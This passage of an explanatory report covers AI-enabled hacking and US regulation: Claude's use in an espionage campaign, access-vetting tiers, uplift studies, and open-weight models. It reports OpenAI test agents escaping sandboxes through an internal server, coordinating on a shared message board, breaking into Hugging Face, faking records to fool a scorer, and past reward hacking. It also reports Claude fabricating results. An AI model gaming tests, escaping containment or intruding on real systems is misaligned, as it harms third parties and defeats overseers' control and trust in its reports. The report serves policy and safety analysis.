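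The hackers targeted about thirty organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The hackers chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, mainly to approve the next stage or decide what to steal. Claude sometimes made up results or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its output.

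Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers, the automated filters that flag malicious use, and began developing ways to detect such attacks earlier. None of this limited the training of new models. Anthropic asked why anyone should keep developing models that spies can use like this, and answered that defenders need the same abilities.

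This is an unusually clear case of what Stone calls an intentional story. The hackers chose their victims and wanted the data, and nobody has suggested that Claude acted on its own initiative.

### What outside researchers doubted

Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that security firms normally share after an attack so that others can check their own systems. Without them, outsiders could not confirm who the hackers were or how many networks they had entered. The Stack quotes a security consultant who summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, but corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in all, often several per second.

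The academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* mostly questioned how independent the AI had been. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90% figure hard to accept and thought existing software could have been similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought much of the account was plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but was alarmed that an AI had coordinated them.

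The Democratic senator Chris Murphy quickly responded to the report with alarm. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that he was being played by people who wanted "regulatory capture", or rules that serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Meta published open-weight models at the time and stood to lose from strict rules, so LeCun had an interest too. Anthropic did advertise Claude's abilities in the report, but it also told customers and governments that spies had used Claude successfully, which a company would be unlikely to invent about its own product.

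For blame, the exact percentage matters little. If Claude did only half the work, the hackers still intended all of the harm.

### Why misuse points to access rules

The victims of a state's hackers can rarely sue them or have them arrested, so governments and companies look for someone else who can prevent the next attack. The developer can do so by refusing service, but it can't easily decide whom to refuse by the topic of a request, because a company testing its own network asks for much the same things as a criminal attacking it. Uren argues that only the user's intent distinguishes the two (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, 2026). Developers can't observe intent, so they check identity and credentials.

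An account ban is the simplest access rule, and it usually comes late. Anthropic banned the hackers after they had entered some networks. A banned user can also come back, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, so if its attribution is right, the group had got past one access rule before the ban.

Vetting checks users before they start work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) described three levels of access. Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards, verified defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, and a small group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks on systems they are testing. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the vetting controlled access to looser safeguards more than to greater capability.

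Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | What applicants must show | Users allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie; organisations also give registration details | No default limit |
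| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences | Organisations | Evidence of a security programme or professional testing record, and background checks | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Authority to test such systems, in a review that involves the US government | 25 |

Anthropic normally keeps participants' data so that it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw access whenever it sees a violation. It also requires customers to replace their access keys, which work like passwords for software, at least every seven days, presumably to limit how long a stolen key is useful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal case in which an attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks. Checking a customer's passport does not stop a thief who has the customer's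 key, or a model that hacks without being told to, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

The strictest access rule is to withhold a model from the public. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview would go only to selected organisations, because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Epoch AI, a research group, later combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend.

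The first partners were eleven organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, plus more than forty others that maintain important software. They had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June 2, when Anthropic added about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). CyberScoop reports that Anthropic still refused a general release then because it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

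Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. "Kingmakers" is a fair description, because a hospital group or a small country's power company depended on a private firm to judge whether its defences deserved the best tools. Anyone left out had to hope that the chosen organisations would fix the flaws in shared software.

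Anthropic loosened the restriction within six months. Since October, independent researchers with an ordinary paid subscription have been able to apply for access to a newer Mythos model and expect an answer in about two days. Anthropic trained several successors to Mythos Preview while it was restricting access, so the restriction limited who could use the models but apparently didn't slow their improvement.

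It is hard to tell how much misuse the restrictions prevented. In its September 2026 report, which covers suspected state spies, extortion gangs and a lone political hacker, Anthropic says the methods of the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. None of those attackers used a Mythos model or its more widely available relative, Claude Fable. This would be expected if the safeguards worked, but Anthropic can only report the misuse it detects.

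### Uplift

A model is part of the cause of an attack only if it gave the attacker something they could not otherwise have obtained. Researchers call this uplift, which means how much more people can do with a model than with everything else available to them.

Suppose low-skilled criminals make 1,000 attempts to break into company networks. They succeed 20 times with search engines and ordinary hacking tools, and 60 times when they also use a frontier model. The model raises their success rate from 2% to 6%, an uplift of 4 percentage points, or a factor of three. At least 40 of the 60 break-ins would not have happened without the model.

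If the model also saves enough labour for the same criminals to make 2,000 attempts, they succeed 120 times, and the harm is six times what it was. Measuring only success per attempt would miss half of this effect. Anthropic's analysts therefore look at speed, scale and depth when they estimate uplift.

The answer also depends on the comparison. If a free open-weight model would have given the criminals 50 successes in 1,000 attempts, the frontier model adds only 10, increasing successes by a factor of 1.2. A victim suing the frontier model's developer would want the first comparison, because only its factor of three passes a test that some American courts use when only statistical evidence is available, as in many cases about toxic chemicals. These courts ask whether the exposure more than doubled the risk, because then it more likely than not caused a given injury.

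Anthropic reported that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in the espionage campaign, but that figure doesn't measure uplift, meaning how much more the group achieved than it could have without Claude. State-backed groups were breaking into companies and ministries long before language models existed, and this one relied mostly on standard, publicly available security tools. Claude probably let it attack more targets with fewer people. Nobody has published an estimate of the uplift, so its size is unknown.

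Uplift was probably larger for a hacker whose files the security firm OALABS Research examined in 2026. Uren reports that the hacker broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker's instructions were often vague, and the AI supplied much of the skill the hacker seemed to lack. But this is one case, and there is no similar hacker who tried the same thing without AI to compare it with.

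### A trial with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that provides that comparison. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The AI group could choose among the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, running without the usual safety classifiers. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

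The main test was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but with nine successes in all, chance could easily have produced this difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have greatly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

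The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, far higher than the actual rates. They later calculated that, at the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In a further analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the individual steps of most tasks.

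The trial is fair evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not greatly help novices, though the models may have helped a little. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows how to handle equipment.

The finding may not hold for later models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, two of the newest models in the trial, arrived when it was nearly over, Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The models often made mistakes about which materials to use, and newer specialised tools make fewer such errors. People are also learning to use AI better, whereas 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

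The laboratory study is an even weaker guide to hacking. Its participants had to handle the cells themselves, however good the advice was. An AI agent attacking a network can do most of the work itself, so its user needs much less skill.

### When anyone can download the model

If uplift is large, people who want to limit training can argue that the attack depended on a capability some developer chose to create. Their opponents can accept this and reply that keeping the capability away from criminals is enough. That is possible only while developers control who has the model, and they lose that control when anyone publishes the weights of an equally capable one. Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-level model on a desktop computer.

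*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that the best recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On AISI's simulated networks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out two months after Anthropic detected the espionage campaign. Hackers could therefore probably repeat that campaign now without an Anthropic account. The models' own safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests, and the open models were cheaper to run.

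Supporters of access rules reply that a delay of a few months is worthwhile because defenders with early access can find and fix flaws before attackers get comparable tools. The 10,000 flaws that Anthropic's partners found partly support this. But organisations that use the affected software remain exposed until they install the fixes, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that many systems go without such fixes for months or years. It recommends that governments pay for installing fixes and for securing open-source software, which would help whether or not access rules hold.

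The lag may also be longer for the most dangerous abilities. AISI warned that its figures did not predict when open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the newest frontier models. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 by 32% to 24%, TechInformed reports, but achieved the hardest outcome on none of 41 tasks involving the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's weights, so this gap provides extra time only until somebody releases a better open model.

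Access rules might also lengthen the lag. Some developers train their models on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 was weak at the hardest tasks. Anthropic has accused seven Chinese laboratories of copying Claude in this way, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. The largest operation, which Anthropic linked to Alibaba, used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Better identity checks would make this more expensive, though the number of fraudulent accounts shows that the existing checks worked poorly.

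Another argument for access rules is that many attackers still use closed models. Every attacker in Anthropic's September report chose Claude although free alternatives existed, perhaps because it was better or easier to use. While attackers use a closed model, its developer can see them, ban them and warn their victims. Stricter vetting could, however, drive the more careful attackers to run models on private hardware, where nobody can do this.

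The open-weight objection does not by itself justify a limit on training, however. An American limit would not bind Moonshot or the makers of GLM-5.2, which could keep publishing models while American developers waited. It might slow these Chinese companies indirectly if they rely on copying American models, but the limit would have to cover them too to reliably keep such capabilities off home computers.

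## The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, although no person had picked the target or asked for an attack. The hackers who misused Claude, by contrast, had chosen their own victims. OpenAI's models were taking an internal test with no customer involved. OpenAI had trained them, built the system they ran on and supplied their instructions, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. This makes it easy to identify the responsible company, but does not settle which of its activities a new rule should cover.

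### Two months of warning signs

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct access to the internet. But the agents could install software from an internal server that was connected to the internet. In a technical report published on August 26, OpenAI described how agents had been misusing that server since the spring.

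| Date (2026) | The agents | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left one another notes on the server during training, then used it to reach the internet | One team saw some of this in late May |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator control of the server during an ExploitGym test | A security alert led staff to the test, and those on call advised that it need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Used the server so heavily that it failed | Security staff found the takeover, rebuilt the server and let the tests resume |
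| July 8–10 | Set up a new message board, got back onto the internet and found Hugging Face users' credentials in public view | Did not notice |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| July 16–17 | Were by then attacking OpenAI's own research systems | Contacted Hugging Face, which had just announced the breach, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19–21 | Gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers | Traced a new alert to the test, stopped it, found the link to Hugging Face and announced it |

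The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some private data, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. But about 1,200 of them used the new message board, and some 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran the investigation with Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

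In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been trying to steal solutions to the test. But METR found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been looking for information about the test's automated scorer so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would fail them unless they had used the intended flaw, which was impossible in many tasks. OpenAI's scorer did not check for this, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first day and passed.

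METR inferred this motive from the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. That is better evidence than the PocketOS agent's "confession", which it wrote after the deletion. However, written reasoning can leave out part of what drives a model's behaviour.

### Hugging Face's first explanation

When Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, it knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not whose they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that the agents could have used either a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Both possibilities suggested misuse, and the company reported the attack to law enforcement.

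For five days, the public evidence favoured access rules. A legislator drafting a bill that week might have proposed identity checks for customers or limits on publishing weights, neither of which would have stopped OpenAI's own staff from running a test.

The disclosure also described how safeguards hindered Hugging Face's analysis of the attack. The company first tried commercial models, but they blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. After the emergency, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its vetted-access programme, which should help next time.

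### What the breach depended on

The break-in would not have happened without a highly capable model, since a much weaker one could not have found the unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale, so a rule based on model size would probably have covered both or neither. Persistence may have mattered more than size. Some Sol agents did reproduce one of the attacks and copy private data, but nobody has published a test of whether Sol agents would have got as far on their own.

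OpenAI had turned off the filters that stop its public models from hacking, because a model that refuses to hack would make the test useless. It had also left out protections that need not have spoiled the test, such as the fuller instructions it gives its public models and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the standard ChatGPT set-up can make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. If that set-up had reduced the number of agents on the message board by the same factor, about a dozen of the 1,200 would have remained. A dozen might still have been enough for the break-in, because a single agent started the board and a single agent found the credentials.

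If the sandboxes had had no route to the internet, even through another machine, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face, whatever they were inclined to do. Agents had already reached the internet through the same server in May and taken control of it in June, so the escape looks less like an accident, even though OpenAI had tested the sandbox and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI cut the server off from this kind of work on July 20. It could presumably have done so earlier, though its research would have suffered somewhat.

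Staff also had chances to intervene. Those who investigated the June 27 alert learned that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the leaders who dealt with the July failure didn't know this. They fixed the flaws they had found and let the tests restart. If staff had stopped the tests in June until somebody had explained the messages, the July breach probably wouldn't have happened.

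OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Staff would still have had to act on the alert, though, and in June they had let the run continue. OpenAI's summary says some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, while its technical report, published the same day, says they "could have". A plaintiff would prefer "should" because it comes closer to admitting a lack of reasonable care.

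The test also gave the agents a reason to cheat. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30 to 40% of the programs may be impossible to attack in the intended way. The agents had very large computing budgets, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the board.

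Training is the hardest cause to test. OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that they had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time but had no proper way to do it, so it gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and was also rewarded.

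Probing of this kind became more common during one of the runs that produced the research model. Data sharing between agents that were supposed to be separate also rose sharply, perhaps because OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in other tasks.

OpenAI says only that these rewards "may have contributed" to the breach. To find out whether they did, someone would have to train the same model without them and give it the same test, and nobody has published such an experiment. The evidence comes only from OpenAI, but it is fairly credible because a company has little reason to invent a story in which it taught its own model to break rules.

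Hugging Face's flaws and the credentials that users left in public view also pass the but-for test. But any website could be the next target, and securing them all would be far harder than regulating the few companies that run tests like this one.

### OpenAI, METR and the critics

OpenAI attributed the breach to a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assignments, which it called "a rare and unexpected confluence of events." It promised to strengthen isolation, widen monitoring and use training that rewards agents for stopping when a task is broken. Staff who receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

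METR's investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI set the period, June 26 to July 13, and almost all the records the investigators saw dated from July 7 or later. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR took no payment and said that, except where it noted otherwise, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editing decisions.

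Three people spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read. They relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. METR warned that these AI summaries might be too charitable to the agents under investigation.

The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, and reasonable evidence of why. It did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its remedies would work. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, the NTSB examined Uber's staffing and safety management as well as the car. The Decoder reports that METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents before it began this work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points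 out that OpenAI's account left out the prompt it had given the agents. METR partly fills this gap, reporting that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended flaw.

Critics found OpenAI's explanation too ordinary. They support most of its fixes, but argue that some tasks will always be broken and some servers will always have flaws, so a model that responds to every obstacle by looking for a way to cheat will eventually find one. OpenAI concedes in its report that it is difficult to make every task solvable in the intended way at the scale of its training, which partly supports the critics' argument. METR also mentions reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards, which makes "rare" a doubtful description.

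The agents' written reasoning also supports the critics. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, yet over 90% of those that had been on the board for some hours before the attack joined it. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then carried on after another agent posted a "GO" without the authority to give one. A few agents refused to take part.

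The most alarming reading, that the agents were trying to escape human control, has weaker support. At least 96 transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done, but wherever METR found agents explaining the tampering, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. The critics also have no proven method for training a model that never looks for a forbidden shortcut. Until someone develops one, developers will need the ordinary fixes even if the critics are right.

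### One breach, three possible rules

The model's capability was one cause of the break-in, because a less capable model would have stayed in its sandbox. People who consider this the decisive cause have a reason to support limits on how capable the models that companies train can be, or a rule that companies must get permission before running such models internally.

OpenAI also ran the test badly. The remedy for that would be standards like those for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, with no route to the outside, constant monitoring, and a duty to stop and report when something gets out. A company that met these standards could keep training stronger models.

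If the agents learned to break rules in training, regulators might require developers to check what their training rewards and to pause a run when cheating increases. Such a rule would be hard to write because, as OpenAI notes, developers sometimes want an agent to find a hidden shortcut. An inspector would have to distinguish ingenuity from cheating across an enormous number of tasks. The rule could slow a training run, but it would not limit how capable the finished model could be.

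All three count as training rules, which also cover testing and internal use. Access and deployment rules, which were enough for most of the earlier cases, did not apply here because there was no customer and no product. Of the three, only the rule based on capability would directly stop a company from building a stronger model. Anyone who wants that has to show that better isolation and training would not be enough. The evidence from July doesn't show this, because OpenAI had not tried either properly.

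OpenAI itself stopped all training of the research model on July 25. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Neither the chatbot deaths nor the Grok scandal had led a developer to announce anything similar. OpenAI used the pause to secure its systems and check its models' behaviour, so even a rule about safe testing could delay stronger models if companies had to stop work to comply.

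### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. On July 30 it disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model not meant for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

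Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the problem in six, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six affected the same organisation, according to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*.

Anthropic said a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, Irregular, had left these models' test environment connected to the internet, so they did not have to break out of it. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, and a model that has been told everything around it is simulated has less reason to treat a real system as off limits. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had written that their target was outside the task. Poor test management therefore explains these intrusions better than it explains the Hugging Face breach. Proper isolation would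 have prevented all three intrusions, but a rule requiring it would have to cover outside testers as well as developers.

Hugging Face detected its attackers within days. But Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case had not noticed the intrusions, so a rule that relied on victims to report such break-ins would have missed most of Anthropic's.

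## Whom American authorities held responsible after the Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face breach is the best test so far of whether lawmakers respond to a disobedient agent by restricting training. No customer or thief took part, and OpenAI said that rewards in training might have contributed. By the end of September, AI companies had disclosed further incidents in which their models hacked government websites and outside companies, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Members of Congress proposed several bills aimed at developers, but these would mostly make developers pay after an attack or let the government switch off a dangerous model. None would limit how capable the models that companies train can be.

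### The hacking law requires intent

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a person who broke into a company the way OpenAI's agents did would have committed a crime. The main federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, whose broadest provision punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. The agents entered Hugging Face's servers and took data, but prosecutors cannot charge an agent, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to go there.

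*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), by three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, points to a possible way around this, a provision on people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly cause damage. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI disregarded a known risk when it switched off the safeguards of a model skilled at hacking and left it a route to the internet. The June alert, after which staff let the test continue, would help that argument. But recklessness in this provision applies only to the damage. The prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody meant to gain access, not just that they knew agents might escape.

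The lawyers also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers. Morris did not direct the program after releasing it. But he had written it to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had told its agents to attack only the program in the test.

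On August 4, 2026, the federal appeals court that covers California reversed a preliminary order against Perplexity, which makes a browser with an AI assistant that can buy things on Amazon for its user. Amazon had sued in November 2025 and won the order in March, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The appeals court reasoned that "whoever" in the hacking law means a person, and that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in Masnick, *Ninth Circuit*, 2026). The user's own browser sent the requests to Amazon, so Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers.

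This reasoning does not fit the breach well. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that the court noted the assistant could not work wholly independently and relied on its user's directions. OpenAI's agents found their target without directions. If the agents were still only a tool, the "person" using it was OpenAI, because the statute's definition of a person includes corporations. The prosecutor would then have a defendant but would still face the same difficulty over what OpenAI intended.

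Masnick says commentators generally thought prosecutors were unlikely to bring charges over the OpenAI and Anthropic intrusions, and adds that the small amount of damage also makes charges less likely. He quotes TechCrunch's suggestion that the Justice Department might be keener to prosecute if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company.

Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, but for which nobody would be liable today (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, also thinks the need to prove intent limits hacking law, but he is more hopeful about civil courts. He told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that AI companies could be held accountable under state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and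 deceptive trade practices. He also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

Ohm is probably right about an attack that injures people, since negligence does not require intent. Weil's warning is more persuasive for a break-in like the one in July. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and a company that spends weeks checking its servers and replacing its passwords has mostly lost money. The hacking statute lets victims sue, but only over violations of the statute, so intent matters again. The Patriot Act of 2001 also barred suits under the statute over negligently designed software.

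### The bills in Congress

Two days after OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If the Department of Homeland Security believed that a model might cause "catastrophic harm" (SiliconANGLE, 2026), it could order leading developers to take any of these steps after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. A violation could cost a developer up to $20 million (Washington Examiner, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). Congress had not passed the bill by August 6, when Lieu called for it to do so within the year.

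The bill would probably not have stopped the breach. OpenAI took about a week to connect its own test to the breach, so during the attack nobody could have told Homeland Security which model to switch off. Stolen credentials and four copied repositories also might not count as catastrophic harm. A kill switch would be more useful in a longer attack, after somebody has identified the model responsible.

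On the same day, six House members from both parties proposed that independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department review the security of the developers of the most powerful models (Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026)). This proposal fits the breach better, because an auditor inspecting OpenAI's test systems in June might have asked why supposedly isolated agents could use a server with an internet connection. The bill's effect would depend on whether auditors could examine internal tests as well as products.

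The Stop Rogue AI Act would assign liability according to practical control. Forkast, a weak source for legislative detail, reports that developers could not easily pass responsibility to users if a system's design or safety settings contributed to the harm. Forkast links the bill to the breach, where this test would be easy to apply because OpenAI controlled everything. A court applying it to the PocketOS deletion would have had to divide practical control among Anthropic, Cursor, Railway and PocketOS.

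The AI Agent Accountability Act is the most detailed answer to the problem of intent. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced it by October 1, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The bill would amend the hacking statute and impose criminal and civil liability, with different tests for the operator, who runs the agent, and the developer.

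*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a bill that would make an operator liable for recklessness, which roughly means running an AI agent despite knowing that it might well hack somebody. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

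The developer's test is easier for a prosecutor to meet, because "should have known" describes ordinary carelessness. Suppose a small car-rental firm gives a coding agent too many permissions, and the agent breaks into a supplier's network. The firm may have been careless, but if it never imagined this could happen, it was not reckless. The developer has usually tested the model's hacking skills and published the scores, so it could hardly deny knowing about them. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable.

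OpenAI was both operator and developer in July, so prosecutors could have used either legal test if the bill had been law. OpenAI plainly knew its models could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it. It would have had to argue that it was reasonable to run the evaluation without the usual filters, without monitoring the agents' written reasoning, and on a server that agents had already misused. OpenAI could answer that the evaluation would not have worked with the filters on, but this would not excuse the other two decisions.

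Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, went further with the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, a developer would have to pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. Hugging Face would not have to show what a careful developer would have done differently in training, which is what makes negligence so hard to prove against developers. The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would make developers pay only for harm from a defective or carelessly designed product. Trahan released the CLAIM Act as a draft on October 7, so it was not as far along as Hawley and Murphy's bill.

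Any bill that has not become law by January 3, 2027, lapses when the current Congress ends, and its sponsors have to start again.

### Proposals that came closer to training

Some proposals would affect a developer before its model attacks anyone. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued after the breach that the national laboratories and government security experts should lead the testing of frontier models (Senate Commerce Committee). In October she released a framework on catastrophic AI risks on the same day that Trahan's draft came out, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In September 2025, ten months before the breach, Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill for a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Their bill is a good example of Kingdon's proposals waiting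 for a problem.

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The power to block models would be the strongest of these measures, but if it covers only releases, a company could keep training a blocked model and using it internally. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the July attack, so a ban on its release would not have prevented the attack.

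The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Even before the breach, some members of Congress wanted to stop states from regulating training in particular. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In exchange, it would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Trahan's proposals could work together, because strict liability for harm does not regulate how a company develops its models.

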